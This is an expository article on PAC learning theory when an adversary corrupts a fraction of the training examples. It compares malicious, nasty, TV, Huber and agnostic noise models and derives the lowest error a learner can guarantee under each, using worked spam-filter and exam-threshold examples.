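# Distribution-free PAC learning from adversarially corrupted training data

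## Learning from examples when the input distribution is unknown

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is a mathematical model of how a program can learn a classification rule from labelled examples. It belongs to computational learning theory, which studies what rules an algorithm can learn and how much data and time it needs. In the basic model, every example is genuine. In a harder version, an adversary may replace some of the examples with anything, and the question is how accurate a classifier the program can still guarantee on genuine inputs. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) connects this version to research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in a real system's training set. Researchers describe results on corrupted data in the basic model's terms and compare them with what is possible on clean data.

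### The PAC guarantee

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, set out the PAC model to study how a program could learn to recognise a concept without anyone programming the recognition rule into it. The domain X is the set of all possible inputs, such as all strings of n bits or all points on a line. A concept is a rule that labels every input 1 (positive) or 0 (negative). The learner knows in advance a set of concepts, the concept class C, and knows that one of them, the target concept c, produces the labels. It does not know which one, and it does not know the probability distribution D from which the inputs are drawn.

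Each training example is a pair (x, c(x)), with x an independent draw from D. After receiving m of these pairs the learner outputs a hypothesis h, a classifier that may or may not belong to C. The error of h is the probability that it mislabels a fresh input:

err(h) = Pr over x from D of [h(x) ≠ c(x)].

A learner for C is a PAC learner if there is a sample size m(ε, δ) for which the following holds. For every c in C, every distribution D over X, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1, a sample of m(ε, δ) examples leads the learner to output an h with

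Pr over the sample of [err(h) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

The accuracy parameter ε limits how often the trained classifier errs on new inputs ("approximately correct"). The failure probability δ limits how often training produces a classifier with error above ε ("probably"). In general, neither can be zero. Some inputs are so rare that a sample of reasonable size will probably miss them, and occasionally a sample is very unrepresentative, such as one that repeats the same input many times.

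The learner and the sample size function m are fixed before the target concept c and the distribution D are chosen, so the same m must be large enough for every c in C and every D. The learner may assume that c is in C, but it must handle distributions of any shape, including ones that put nearly all their weight on a few inputs.

A learner can succeed without knowing D because D supplies both the training inputs and the inputs on which h is later judged. If D rarely produces some input, the sample will probably lack it, but misclassifying it adds almost nothing to h's error rate. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, compares the learner to an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah. That knowledge may be useless in a rain forest, and the PAC guarantee likewise does not cover inputs drawn from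 a different distribution.

Valiant's original definition used a single parameter for both error and failure probability, a simplification he acknowledged. The learner received only positive examples and, in some cases, could also query an oracle. The version above, with two parameters and both positive and negative examples, has since become standard.

### A worked example: finding a pass mark

Suppose a program sees exam scores marked "pass" or "fail" and has to work out the pass mark. The inputs are real numbers, and the class C contains, for each threshold t (infinity included), the concept c_t that labels x positive if x ≥ t and negative otherwise. A simple learner estimates the threshold as t′, the smallest score labeled positive in its sample. If no score in the sample is labeled positive, it labels everything negative.

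Every positive score lies at or above the true t, so t′ can only be too high. The hypothesis errs on scores from t up to, but not including, t′, and nowhere else. To bound this error, start at t and move right until the stretch covered has probability ε under D. Call this stretch the strip. If even one training score lands in the strip, then t′ lies in the strip as well and the error is at most ε. (Where D puts a lump of probability on one score, the strip ends at the first score that brings its total to ε or more, and the argument survives because the hypothesis errs only strictly below t′. If the scores above t have total probability less than ε, the error is below ε whatever the sample.)

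A single score misses the strip with probability at most 1 − ε, and all m miss it with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. The guarantee therefore holds once (1 − ε)^m ≤ δ. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the smallest m that satisfies this is 90.

The number 90 does not depend on D because the strip is defined by its probability, not its length. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the pass mark is 40, the strip runs from 40 to 45. If nearly all candidates score between 39 and 41, the strip may be a small fraction of a mark wide, but training scores fall in it at the same rate. The estimate may be off by several marks in the first case and by a tiny fraction of a mark in the second, and the learner works without information about which case applies.

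The required sample size is much more sensitive to ε than to δ. Halving ε to 0.025 roughly doubles the sample, to 182, whereas δ must be cut by a factor of a hundred, to 0.0001, to double it to 180.

Any deterministic learner also needs at least 90 examples. Suppose D produces a low score with probability 0.05, or very slightly more, and a high score otherwise. In 89 draws, the low score fails to appear about 1.04% of the time. The sample then doesn't show whether that score is a pass, so whichever answer the learner gives, the target may be a threshold that makes it wrong. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues used this construction in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989) to show that every nontrivial class needs at least ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ) examples.

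They also treated a two-dimensional version of the pass-mark problem, in which the concepts are rectangles with sides parallel to the axes and the learner outputs the smallest rectangle containing the positive examples. The proof uses four strips of probability ε/4, one along each side, instead of a single strip, and shows that (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples suffice, or 480 at the same ε and δ.

### VC dimension and the number of examples

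Strips do not extend easily to circles or tilted rectangles. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, named after the statisticians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, works for every class. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling those points, some concept in the class produces exactly that labelling. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinite if the class shatters sets of every size.

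Thresholds have d = 1. A single point can receive either label, depending on whether t lies above or below it, but for two points x₁ < x₂, no threshold labels x₁ positive and x₂ negative. Intervals on the line, positive inside and negative outside, have d = 2. An interval can contain both of two points, either one alone, or neither, but it cannot contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. Axis-parallel rectangles in the plane have d = 4, half-spaces in n dimensions have d = n + 1, and the class of all finite unions of intervals has infinite VC dimension.

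The standard general-purpose learner is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which outputs the concept in C that disagrees with the fewest training examples. On clean data the target disagrees with none, so ERM returns a concept that fits the whole sample. The pass-mark learner is an instance. Blumer and colleagues proved that for any class of finite VC dimension (subject to a mild measure-theoretic condition) every such learner succeeds with

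m = max{ (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) }

examples. For thresholds at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 the formula gives 1,284, against the 90 of the direct argument. The difference is what one pays for a bound that covers every class of dimension 1 and every way of choosing among the concepts that fit.

The proof uses an idea of Vapnik and Chervonenkis to reduce an infinite class to a finite number of labelings. It introduces a second sample of m inputs, used only in the analysis. If a concept with error above ε fits the first sample perfectly, it will very likely make at least εm/2 mistakes on the second. But all 2m inputs are independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to have landed in either half, and the probability that k mistakes all fall in the second half is at most 2^(−k). A class of VC dimension d can label 2m points in at most (2em/d)^d ways, compared with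 2^(2m) for an unrestricted class. The chance that some bad concept fits the sample is thus at most about (2em/d)^d · 2^(−εm/2), which drops below δ once m is of order (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε, again regardless of D.

If the VC dimension d is infinite, no learner can PAC learn the class. For any sample size m, take 2m points that the class shatters and let D be uniform on them. The learner sees the labels of at most half of the points. On each of the others, half of the labelings that fit the data give label 1 and half give label 0, so any hypothesis has an error of at least 1/4 on average over the possible targets. For some target, the learner's expected error is therefore at least 1/4. A class is thus PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, ignoring computation time.

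For decades it was unknown whether the log(1/ε) factor was necessary. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) removed it by taking a majority vote among ERM classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the sample. The resulting sample size, of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε, matches the known lower bound up to a constant. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) showed that a majority vote of three ERM classifiers is enough, each trained on a separate third of the sample. The vote errs only where at least two of the three err, and independent classifiers seldom err in the same place. The theorem settles the rate of growth, but its constant of ten million is too large for the bound to be useful in practice. With the pass-mark numbers, it gives a sample size of more than a billion. For most purposes, the noise-free sample size can be taken as d/ε up to logarithms.

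### Running time, and distributions known in advance

ERM specifies which hypothesis to choose but not how to find it. A finite class C can be learned from (1/ε) ln(|C|/δ) examples, so, as Servedio points out, polynomially many examples suffice to learn the class of all Boolean circuits of polynomial size. However, finding a circuit that fits them may be computationally hard. Valiant observed that if a cipher withstands an attacker who can have messages of his choice encrypted, then its encryption function is easy to compute but cannot be learned efficiently, which usually means with running time and sample size polynomial in the input length and 1/ε.

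Running time can also depend on the form the learner's output must take. Pitt and Valiant, in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*, considered formulas such as (x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄), an "or" of two conjunctions. A learner that must output a formula of the same form cannot be efficient for all distributions unless R = NP, that is, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The formula above is equivalent to (x₁ or x₃) and (x₁ or x₄) and (x₂ or x₃) and (x₂ or x₄), and a learner that may output an "and" of two-variable clauses can solve the problem in polynomial time. This is the main reason for letting h lie outside C.

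So far, we have considered distribution-free (also called "distribution-independent") learning, in which a single learner's guarantee must hold for every D. A fixed-distribution learner need only succeed on one known distribution, such as the uniform distribution on n-bit strings. This requirement is weaker, and the VC criterion does not apply to it. For example, finite unions of intervals have infinite VC dimension, but if D is known to be supported on ten particular points, only 2^10 labellings matter and a modest sample is enough.

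The weaker, fixed-distribution guarantee is also less useful for building other learners. Boosting turns a learner slightly better than guessing into an accurate one by running it repeatedly on data reweighted to emphasize the examples it got wrong. Each reweighting changes the input distribution, and only a distribution-free learner keeps its guarantee when that happens. Servedio notes that this is why accuracy boosting works in general only in the distribution-free model.

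### When the examples may be false

When some training examples are false, the data the learner receives differs from the clean distribution D with labels from c. Error is always measured on the clean distribution, as Kearns and Li define it in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. This matches how the classifier will be used. A spam filter trained on mail that includes mislabelled messages from spammers still has to sort ordinary mail. Measuring its error on the corrupted mixture would reward it for copying the spammers' labels. Spammers could also raise any filter's error by sending the same message twice with opposite labels, since no filter can get both right. The drawback of the clean definition is that the learner has no clean data on which to test itself, because any examples it sets aside come from the same corrupted source.

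Valiant gave up the assumption of perfect data within a year. *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (Valiant, 1985) introduced a model, now called malicious noise, in which each requested example is corrupted independently with a fixed probability. A corrupted example can be anything, and may even be chosen by an adversary with unlimited computing power who knows the target, the distribution and the learner's current state. Four decades later, Blanc and colleagues still describe the noise-free assumption as strong and arguably unrealistic.

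Kearns and Li had in mind everyday failures as well as deliberate attacks, such as a teacher who is sometimes mistaken, an unreliable transmission line, or a hardware fault. Such faults may be rare, but they can corrupt data in ways that nobody would think to model. Valiant's framework is also attractive because it makes no assumptions about the input distribution, and Kearns and Li thought it hard to justify insisting on that while assuming that the errors take a convenient form. A worst-case model is too pessimistic for a faulty cable, but its guarantees still hold there, whereas a guarantee that relies on well-behaved errors no longer applies when the errors violate that assumption. Since the model leaves the form of the errors open, it restricts only their number, through the contamination rate η, which is the expected fraction of training examples that the adversary controls.

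## What the adversary may do to the training sample

The contamination rate η limits how many examples the adversary controls, but two adversaries with the same rate can do very different amounts of damage. One may control only randomly selected examples, while another can inspect the whole sample and choose which examples to control. Eight such adversaries recur in the literature, alongside a benign model in which all corruption is random. A learner's guarantee covers only the adversary it was proved against and any weaker one.

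In all of these corruption models, D_c denotes the distribution of a clean labelled example (x, c(x)), with x drawn from D. The learner asks for n examples and receives the final sample, in which the corrupted examples are not marked. The adversary knows c, D and the learning algorithm.

The same example illustrates each definition. A spam filter trains on 1,000 messages with η = 0.05, and the adversary wants it to fail on Welsh mail. Welsh messages make up 4% of all mail, so a clean sample contains about 40 of them, with a standard deviation of about 6.

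### Chance picks the examples

The benign model, random classification noise, involves no adversary at all. Each of the n examples arises as follows:

1. Draw a clean example (x, c(x)) from D_c.
2. Toss a coin that lands heads with probability η, where η is below 1/2.
3. On heads, reverse the label. On tails, leave it alone.

About 2 of the 40 Welsh messages arrive with the wrong label, and the other 38 outvote them.

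Malicious noise keeps the coin but gives the adversary free rein when it lands heads. For i = 1 to n, in order:

1. Draw a clean example from D_c.
2. Toss the η-coin.
3. On tails, the learner gets the clean example. On heads, the adversary substitutes any input with any label. It knows the first i − 1 examples but none of the later draws.

Strong malicious noise removes the restriction on what the adversary knows:

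1. Draw all n clean examples.
2. Toss the η-coin once for each.
3. Show the adversary the whole sample and every toss. It replaces the examples whose coins landed heads with anything it likes.

Neither adversary can remove all the Welsh mail from the sample. An example is a genuine Welsh message if the draw is Welsh and the coin lands tails, which has probability 0.04 × 0.95 = 0.038, so about 38 genuine Welsh messages survive on average. The chance that none survives is 0.962^1000, or about 1.5 × 10^−17. Seeing the whole sample does not help, because the coin flips are independent of what the messages contain. The adversary can, however, use its 50 or so examples to add Welsh messages with false labels, for instance copies of genuine ones with the label reversed. These will usually outnumber the 38 or so genuine ones, and the sample will then contain Welsh mail with conflicting labels.

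Researchers class these two models as additive even though the adversary replaces examples. If the adversary replaces a random 5% of a sample of 1,000, the remaining examples are just as representative as the full sample. The adversary in effect receives 950 honest examples and adds 50 of its own.

### The adversary picks the examples

Nasty noise, from Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (1999), in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*, takes the choice of examples away from the coin:

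1. Draw n clean examples.
2. The adversary reads them all and chooses a set Z of examples to corrupt. The size of Z must follow the binomial distribution Bin(n, η), which is the distribution of the number of heads in n tosses of the η-coin.
3. The adversary replaces each example in Z with anything it likes.

The condition on Z applies to the distribution of its size over all possible samples, so the adversary may let the size depend on the particular sample, as Blanc and colleagues point out. It can corrupt many examples in one sample and few in another, provided the size is binomially distributed overall.

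This freedom helps the adversary considerably in the Welsh example. Suppose the adversary puts every Welsh message into Z and adds each other message with probability 1/96. Any given message then enters Z with probability 0.04 + 0.96 × 1/96 = 0.05, independently of the rest, so the size of Z follows Bin(1000, 0.05), as the rules require. Z always contains every Welsh message, so the adversary can erase them all from every sample. If it had to fix the size of Z by separate coin tosses before seeing the sample, it would have enough replacements to do this in about 87% of samples.

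After the adversary erases the Welsh messages, the filter still receives 1,000 messages. A distribution-free learner cannot detect that Welsh mail exists or that any is missing.

Fixed-rate nasty noise makes the budget a constant:

1. Draw n clean examples.
2. The adversary reads them all and chooses exactly ηn of them, rounded down.
3. It replaces each chosen example with anything it likes.

The adversary can now replace up to 50 messages in every sample. A clean sample contains more than 50 Welsh messages about 5% of the time, and in those samples a few remain after the replacements. This variant is used mainly in proofs, since a constant budget is easier to handle than a random one.

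In nasty classification noise, the adversary can tamper only with labels:

1. Draw n clean examples.
2. The adversary reads them all and chooses a set Z, whose size must follow Bin(n, η).
3. It may reverse the label of any example in Z. It must leave every input as it is.

All 40 or so Welsh messages now stay in the sample, and with the choice of Z described above, every one of them can have the wrong label. This is worse for the filter than erasure, which would leave it to guess, because the data now consistently point to the wrong answer. An adversary under full nasty noise can also do this.

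### The adversary commits before the sample exists

In the remaining three models the adversary corrupts the distribution and then has no further say. Huber contamination comes from robust statistics, where Peter Huber proposed it in 1964:

1. The adversary chooses an outlier distribution O over labelled examples.
2. Each of the n examples is an independent draw, from D_c with probability 1 − η and from O with probability η.

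The sample thus comes from the mixture (1 − η)D_c + ηO. Whatever O is, each draw is a genuine Welsh message with probability 0.038, as under malicious noise.

TV noise takes its name from total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The distance also has a second description, which the proofs below use. A coupling of two distributions P and Q is a way of drawing a pair (z, z′) together so that z on its own follows P and z′ on its own follows Q. The total variation distance is the smallest probability of z ≠ z′ that any coupling achieves. The model has two steps:

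1. The adversary chooses any distribution D′ over labelled examples that lies within total variation distance η of D_c.
2. The learner receives n independent draws from D′.

Here the adversary can move the 4% of probability on Welsh mail to ordinary English messages. The new distribution is at distance 0.04 from D_c, which is within the limit. No sample will contain any Welsh mail, even though the adversary has not read any messages.

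Agnostic noise is the version that touches only labels:

1. The adversary chooses a labelling function f, possibly a randomised one, that disagrees with c with probability at most η on inputs from D.
2. The learner receives n independent examples (x, f(x)), with x drawn from D.

An adversary who chooses an f that is wrong on all Welsh mail and right elsewhere uses 0.04 of the allowance. Much of the literature on agnostic learning measures a hypothesis's error against f, the corrupted labels. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) distinguishes this from error against the clean target c. The same learner can have different errors under the two measures.

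### Adding, deleting and looking first

The models differ mainly in whether the adversary can remove genuine examples of its choice and in how much of the sample it sees before it acts. The table lists both for each model, along with what happens to the Welsh messages in a sample of 1,000.

| Model | Can it remove chosen examples? | What does it see first? | Welsh messages in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
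| Random classification noise | No adversary | Nothing | About 40, about 2 with wrong labels |
| Huber contamination | No | Nothing | About 38 genuine, up to about 50 false |
| Malicious noise | No | Earlier examples | About 38 genuine, up to about 50 false |
| Strong malicious noise | No | Everything | About 38 genuine, up to about 50 false |
| TV noise | Yes | Nothing | None |
| Fixed-rate nasty noise | Yes | Everything | None in about 95% of samples |
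| Nasty noise | Yes | Everything | None |
| Agnostic noise | No, labels only | Nothing | About 40, all with wrong labels |
| Nasty classification noise | No, labels only | Everything | About 40, all with wrong labels |

For the Welsh messages, the difference between the Huber and TV rows comes entirely from the power to delete, and seeing the sample makes almost no difference. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, separate the two powers formally by giving each type of corruption a cost function and limiting the adversary to an average cost of 1 per example. If any change to an example costs 1/η, the adversary can change a fraction η of the examples. This gives fixed-rate nasty noise when the adversary acts on the sample and TV noise when it acts on the distribution. If changing a label costs 1/η and changing an input has infinite cost,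 the result is nasty classification noise (with a fixed budget) when the adversary acts on the sample and agnostic noise when it acts on the distribution. For additive noise, a fraction η of the slots start out blank, the adversary fills them at no cost, and every other change has infinite cost.

An adaptive adversary corrupts the sample, while an oblivious one corrupts the distribution from which the sample is drawn. Malicious noise falls between the two because its adversary knows the earlier draws but not the later ones. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, describe the difference between adaptive and oblivious adversaries as one of quantifier order. Against an oblivious adversary, a learner must, for every permitted distribution D′, succeed with high probability over a sample from D′. Against an adaptive one, it must, with high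 probability over the clean sample, succeed for every permitted corruption of that sample. The adaptive requirement is harder to meet because the adversary can fit the corruption to the particular sample drawn.

A contrived algorithm shows the gap between adaptive and oblivious adversaries. It takes a series of coin flips and outputs "yes" only if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. Suppose the series has 1,000 fair flips and η = 0.05. The number of heads is never more than 50 away from a multiple of 100, so an adaptive adversary, who can change 50 flips, can always force a "yes". An oblivious adversary can only bias the coin, to somewhere between 45% and 55% heads. Its best choice is to leave the coin fair, and the algorithm then outputs "yes" about 2.5% of the time. Few sensible learners are this brittle, and a learner can remove most of the gap by drawing a larger sample and training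 on a random part of it.

### Which adversaries can imitate which

Adversary A simulates adversary B if, for every strategy of B, A has a strategy that gives the learner a sample with the same distribution. Any guarantee against A then holds against B, with the same ε, δ and η.

A malicious adversary can simulate Huber contamination with any outlier distribution O. Whenever its coin lands heads, which happens with probability η, it submits a fresh draw from O. Each example is then drawn independently from D_c with probability 1 − η and from O with probability η, which is the Huber mixture. This strategy ignores the earlier examples, which the malicious adversary knows, so that adversary may well be able to do more than a Huber adversary.

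Nasty noise simulates TV noise, and this proof needs the loose budget rule. Let D′ be the distribution the TV adversary chose, and take a coupling (z, z′) of D_c and D′ in which z ≠ z′ with probability q ≤ η. The nasty adversary has to turn clean examples z₁, …, zₙ into independent draws from D′ while corrupting a binomially distributed number of them.

1. For each clean example zᵢ, the adversary draws a partner zᵢ′ from the coupling, conditional on zᵢ.
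2. If zᵢ′ ≠ zᵢ, it puts example i into Z.
3. If zᵢ′ = zᵢ, it still puts example i into Z with probability (η − q)/(1 − q).
4. It replaces every example in Z with its partner.

Each example enters Z independently with probability q + (1 − q)(η − q)/(1 − q) = η, so the size of Z follows Bin(n, η). Z contains every example that differs from its partner, so after the last step the sample consists of z₁′, …, zₙ′, which are n independent draws from D′. The third step uses part of the budget on examples that stay the same, only to make the probability exactly η. The Welsh strategy above is an instance of this construction with q = 0.04, where the probability in the third step is 0.01/0.96 = 1/96.

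With a fixed budget the argument fails, because the number of examples that differ from their partners fluctuates and sometimes exceeds ηn. This is why TV noise erases the Welsh mail every time, while fixed-rate nasty noise erases it about 95% of the time. The discrepancy is small, because the standard deviation of a Bin(n, η) budget is below √n, and in the running example it is about 7 examples out of 1,000.

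The other containments have short proofs. A nasty adversary can toss the coins of strong malicious noise itself and corrupt the examples whose coins land heads, so nasty noise simulates strong malicious noise, which in turn simulates ordinary malicious noise. The Huber mixture lies within total variation distance η of D_c, so TV noise includes Huber contamination. TV noise also includes agnostic noise, since the examples (x, f(x)) and (x, c(x)) differ with probability at most η. Nasty classification noise includes agnostic noise by the same strategy as in the proof, and nasty noise includes nasty classification noise. Random classification noise is Huber contamination whose outliers are ordinary inputs with reversed labels.

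Nasty noise is therefore the strongest of these models. Neither malicious noise nor TV noise includes the other, because a malicious adversary can make later examples depend on earlier ones, which independent draws from a D′ cannot reproduce, and a TV adversary can delete examples, which a malicious adversary cannot do. Malicious noise does not include agnostic noise either, since the malicious adversary cannot reverse the labels of all the Welsh messages. For efficient distribution-free learners, however, malicious noise is nearly as hard as nasty noise, up to some extra error.

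### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Assuming an adversary costs a great deal of accuracy. Under random classification noise a learner can get as close to the target as it likes, for any η below 1/2, if it has enough data. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a sample size for ERM over a finite set H of hypotheses:

m = 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

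At η = 0.05, the noise multiplies the sample-size bound by 1/0.81, or about 1.23. The same formula holds if an adversary decides, whenever the coin lands heads, whether to reverse the label. Leaving one of these labels correct instead of reversing it gives the true target one more agreement with the data and gives any rival hypothesis at most one more, so the target's lead never shrinks. If the adversary can write anything into the sample, or choose where the false labels go, then at a fixed η no amount of data brings the guaranteed error down to zero.

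Diochnos shows how much it matters which labels the adversary corrupts, using functions on bit strings whose value depends only on the number of 1s. The inputs are uniformly distributed, and ERM in effect groups the examples by their number of 1s and takes a majority vote in each group. An adversary who chooses its targets can flip just over half the labels, only in selected groups. With long enough strings and a large enough sample, corrupting 5% of the labels this way makes ERM wrong on nearly 10% of inputs. The same number of false labels placed at random would do almost no harm.

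Researchers disagree about whether real data more closely resemble the case where chance scatters the corruption or the case where the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt, and they also disagree about terminology. Diochnos reserves "noise" for processes in which chance decides where tampering can happen as the data come in. He uses "poisoning attack" for settings in which the adversary has a budget and selects its targets, and he counts nasty noise as a poisoning attack despite its name. Bshouty and colleagues presented nasty noise as a generalisation of the earlier noise models, and most later theorists have followed them.

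Anyone who relies on a malicious-noise guarantee has to assume that the people who supply the false examples have no influence over which genuine ones survive. This is plausible if 5% of the users who report spam are themselves spammers, since they can report whatever they like but cannot withdraw other people's reports. It is much less plausible if the attacker can edit the finished dataset. Genuine examples can also be deleted without an attacker. A language detector that discards messages it cannot identify may remove most of the Welsh mail before training starts, and TV noise covers that case even though nobody intended the deletions. The chosen subset is therefore the safer assumption wherever anyone filters or cleans the data, which is nearly everywhere.

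Another complaint concerns the input distribution more than the adversary. Blanc objects that the standard lower bound for nasty noise puts all the disputed probability on one "heavy" input that appears many times in the sample, and in practice a system could memorise the right label for such an input. Diochnos makes a related point about the distribution-free model in general, where a single contrived distribution is enough to prove an impossibility result. Without weakening the adversary, Blanc shows that lower error is possible when no input is heavy, or when the hypothesis may output probabilities. Some of the pessimistic results therefore depend on other assumptions, which one can relax without trusting the data more.

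Blanc and Valiant point out that a practitioner often cannot tell which of the milder models applies. A guarantee against nasty noise makes that decision unnecessary, since the nasty-noise adversary can imitate nearly all the others. Blanc and Valiant also conclude that keeping a dataset private adds little robustness. Hiding the data from an attacker amounts to making an adaptive adversary oblivious, and the two kinds of adversary are equivalent up to a polynomial increase in sample size.

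## The lowest error a deterministic hypothesis can guarantee

A deterministic hypothesis gives each input a single fixed label. If an adversary controls a fraction η of the training examples, a learner that outputs such a hypothesis cannot guarantee an error below η/(1 − η) under malicious noise or 2η under nasty noise, however much data it collects. When η is 5%, these limits are about 5.3% and 10%. Given enough examples, empirical risk minimisation (ERM) gets arbitrarily close to both limits.

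### Two pass marks, one set of data

Kearns and Li proved the malicious-noise limit with their method of induced distributions. They construct two possible targets, each with its own adversary, that produce the same distribution of corrupted examples. The learner then cannot tell which target it faces, and a hypothesis that is accurate for one is inaccurate for the other. Their proof uses four inputs and a learner that can ask separately for positive and negative examples. Diochnos gives a simpler proof, with only two inputs, for the usual model, where all examples come from one source.

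The proof needs two concepts c₁ and c₂ that agree on some input u and disagree on some input v. In the exam problem, c₁ can be a pass mark of 40 and c₂ a pass mark of 41. They agree that a score of 80 is a pass, and they disagree about a score of 40. Let D produce the score 40 with probability p and the score 80 otherwise. Whenever its coin lands heads, the adversary submits a score of 40 with the wrong label. Each example that reaches the learner is then one of three things:

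- a score of 80 marked "pass", with probability (1 − η)(1 − p)
- a score of 40 with its true label, with probability (1 − η)p
- a score of 40 with its false label, with probability η

The true and false labels balance when (1 − η)p = η, so p = η/(1 − η). At η = 0.05, p = 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.0526. The learner then receives 90% scores of 80, 5% scores of 40 marked "pass" and 5% scores of 40 marked "fail". It receives this same mixture whether the pass mark is 40 or 41.

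A deterministic hypothesis has to call a score of 40 either a pass or a fail. Suppose the learner calls it a pass with probability q, taken over the samples and any coin tosses of its own. It is then wrong with probability q if the pass mark is 41 and with probability 1 − q if the pass mark is 40. One of these probabilities is at least 1/2, and a wrong answer gives an error of 5.26%. So no such learner can guarantee an error below 5.26% with a failure probability under one half. This holds for any sample size, because more examples only show more precisely that the labels on a score of 40 split evenly.

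Kearns and Li state the same result as a limit on the noise rate. A learner that guarantees an error below ε cannot tolerate a malicious noise rate of ε/(1 + ε) or more. An adversary with a higher rate can lower its effective rate to exactly this threshold by submitting honest examples part of the time. A classifier that must be more than 99% accurate therefore needs training data with a malicious noise rate below about 0.99%.

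This adversary always submits the same false example, regardless of the earlier examples. It is therefore a Huber adversary whose outlier distribution puts all its weight on that example, so the limit of η/(1 − η) also holds for Huber contamination.

The lower bound does not apply to a few classes. Suppose the only possible targets are "everyone passes" and "everyone fails". These concepts disagree on every input, so no input can serve the purpose that the score of 80 did, and an adversary with η below 1/2 cannot force a tie. The majority label then reveals the target exactly. Kearns and Li call a class distinct if it contains concepts that agree on some inputs and disagree on others in the way the proof requires. Nearly every class of practical interest is distinct. Diochnos gives the example of two conjunctions over n yes/no features, one requiring all n features and the other only the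 first n − 1. They disagree on the input that has every feature except the last.

The method gives a much stricter limit for learners that use only positive examples, as some early PAC algorithms did. Suppose the target is again a conjunction, this time one that requires only the third of n features. The learner should accept every input that lacks just one of the other features and reject the input that lacks only the third. The adversary submits that last input as a positive example, at a rate that makes all n inputs with one missing feature arrive equally often, so the learner cannot tell which one is mislabelled. That input may be the only negative one that ever occurs, in which case a learner that accepts it misclassifies every negative example. Kearns and Li conclude that a learner using only positive examples tolerates a noise rate of less than ε/(n − 1) if it must also succeed with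 probability above 1 − 1/n. With 11 features and η = 0.05, the guaranteed error cannot go below 50%.

### Why choosing the examples nearly doubles the limit

Under nasty noise, Bshouty and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error below 2η for any non-trivial class. The proof, which Blanc outlines, uses the same pair of concepts but makes the disputed input more common. D now produces a score of 40 with probability 2η, which is 10% in the running example. The adversary reads the clean sample and reverses the label on each score of 40 with probability 1/2. Each example is therefore corrupted with probability 2η × 1/2 = η, independently of the others, so the number of corruptions follows Bin(n, η), as the rules require.

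As under malicious noise, 90% of the examples the learner receives are scores of 80, 5% are scores of 40 marked "pass" and 5% are scores of 40 marked "fail". But scores of 40 now make up 10% of genuine exam results instead of 5.26%, so a hypothesis that labels them wrongly has an error of 10%.

Nasty noise allows more error because each corruption can remove a true label from a score of 40 as well as add a false one. In a sample of 1,000 under malicious noise, there are initially about 53 scores of 40. The coin removes two or three of them by chance, and the adversary adds 50 with false labels, mostly in place of scores of 80, which are plentiful. These 50 false labels can cancel about 50 true ones. Under nasty noise, the sample starts with about 100 scores of 40, and the adversary gives false labels to 50 of them, so the same number of corruptions can cancel about 100 true labels. The ratio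 between the two limits is 2(1 − η), which is 1.9 at η = 0.05 and approaches 2 as the noise rate falls.

Deletion alone would cause less error. An adversary that erases every example of an input that has probability 5% leaves the learner to guess its label, and a wrong guess adds 5% error. To reach 10%, the adversary deletes half the true labels and puts false ones in their place. The reduction by Blanc and colleagues from nasty to malicious noise gives the same total, because it turns an error of τ under malicious noise into roughly τ(1 − η) + η under nasty noise, which is 2η when τ = η/(1 − η).

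The nasty adversary in this proof changes only labels, and it handles each score of 40 independently of the rest of the sample. An agnostic adversary can do the same by choosing a labelling function that labels each score of 40 by a fair coin toss. The limit of 2η therefore applies to agnostic noise, nasty classification noise, and TV noise, which includes agnostic noise. For Huber contamination and both kinds of malicious noise, where the examples the adversary controls are chosen at random, the limit is η/(1 − η).

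### How ERM reaches both limits

Write k for the number of corrupted examples in a sample of n, so that k is about ηn. Under malicious noise the argument runs as follows:

1. The target c labels every genuine example correctly, so it disagrees with at most k examples.
2. ERM picks the concept with the fewest disagreements, so its choice h also disagrees with at most k.
3. Even if all of these disagreements fall on genuine examples, h is wrong on at most k of the n − k genuine ones. That is a fraction of about η/(1 − η).
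4. The coin picked the corrupted examples without regard to their content, so the genuine ones are independent draws from the clean distribution. In a large enough sample, the error of h on them is close to its true error.

With 1,000 examples of which 50 are corrupt, h gets at most 50 of the 950 genuine examples wrong, or 5.26%. The last step, from error on the sample to error on fresh inputs, needs a class of finite VC dimension. ERM chose h after seeing the sample, so the two errors must be close for all concepts in the class at once, not just for a single concept fixed in advance. A finite VC dimension ensures this for a large enough sample.

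Under nasty noise the last step fails, because the adversary chose which genuine examples would survive. If it erased all the Welsh mail, a hypothesis could fit every surviving message and still misclassify every Welsh one. The analysis therefore compares h with the clean sample, before the adversary changed it. The learner never sees that sample, but all n of its examples are independent draws from the clean distribution. As before, h has at most k disagreements with the corrupted sample. Restoring the k original examples adds at most k more. So h is wrong on at most 2k of the n clean examples, and its true error is at most 2η plus a margin that shrinks as n grows.

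Both sources of error appear in the exam example. If the pass mark is 40 and ERM picks 41, its hypothesis disagrees with the labels of the 50 scores of 40 that the adversary left alone, and with the original labels of the 50 that the adversary reversed.

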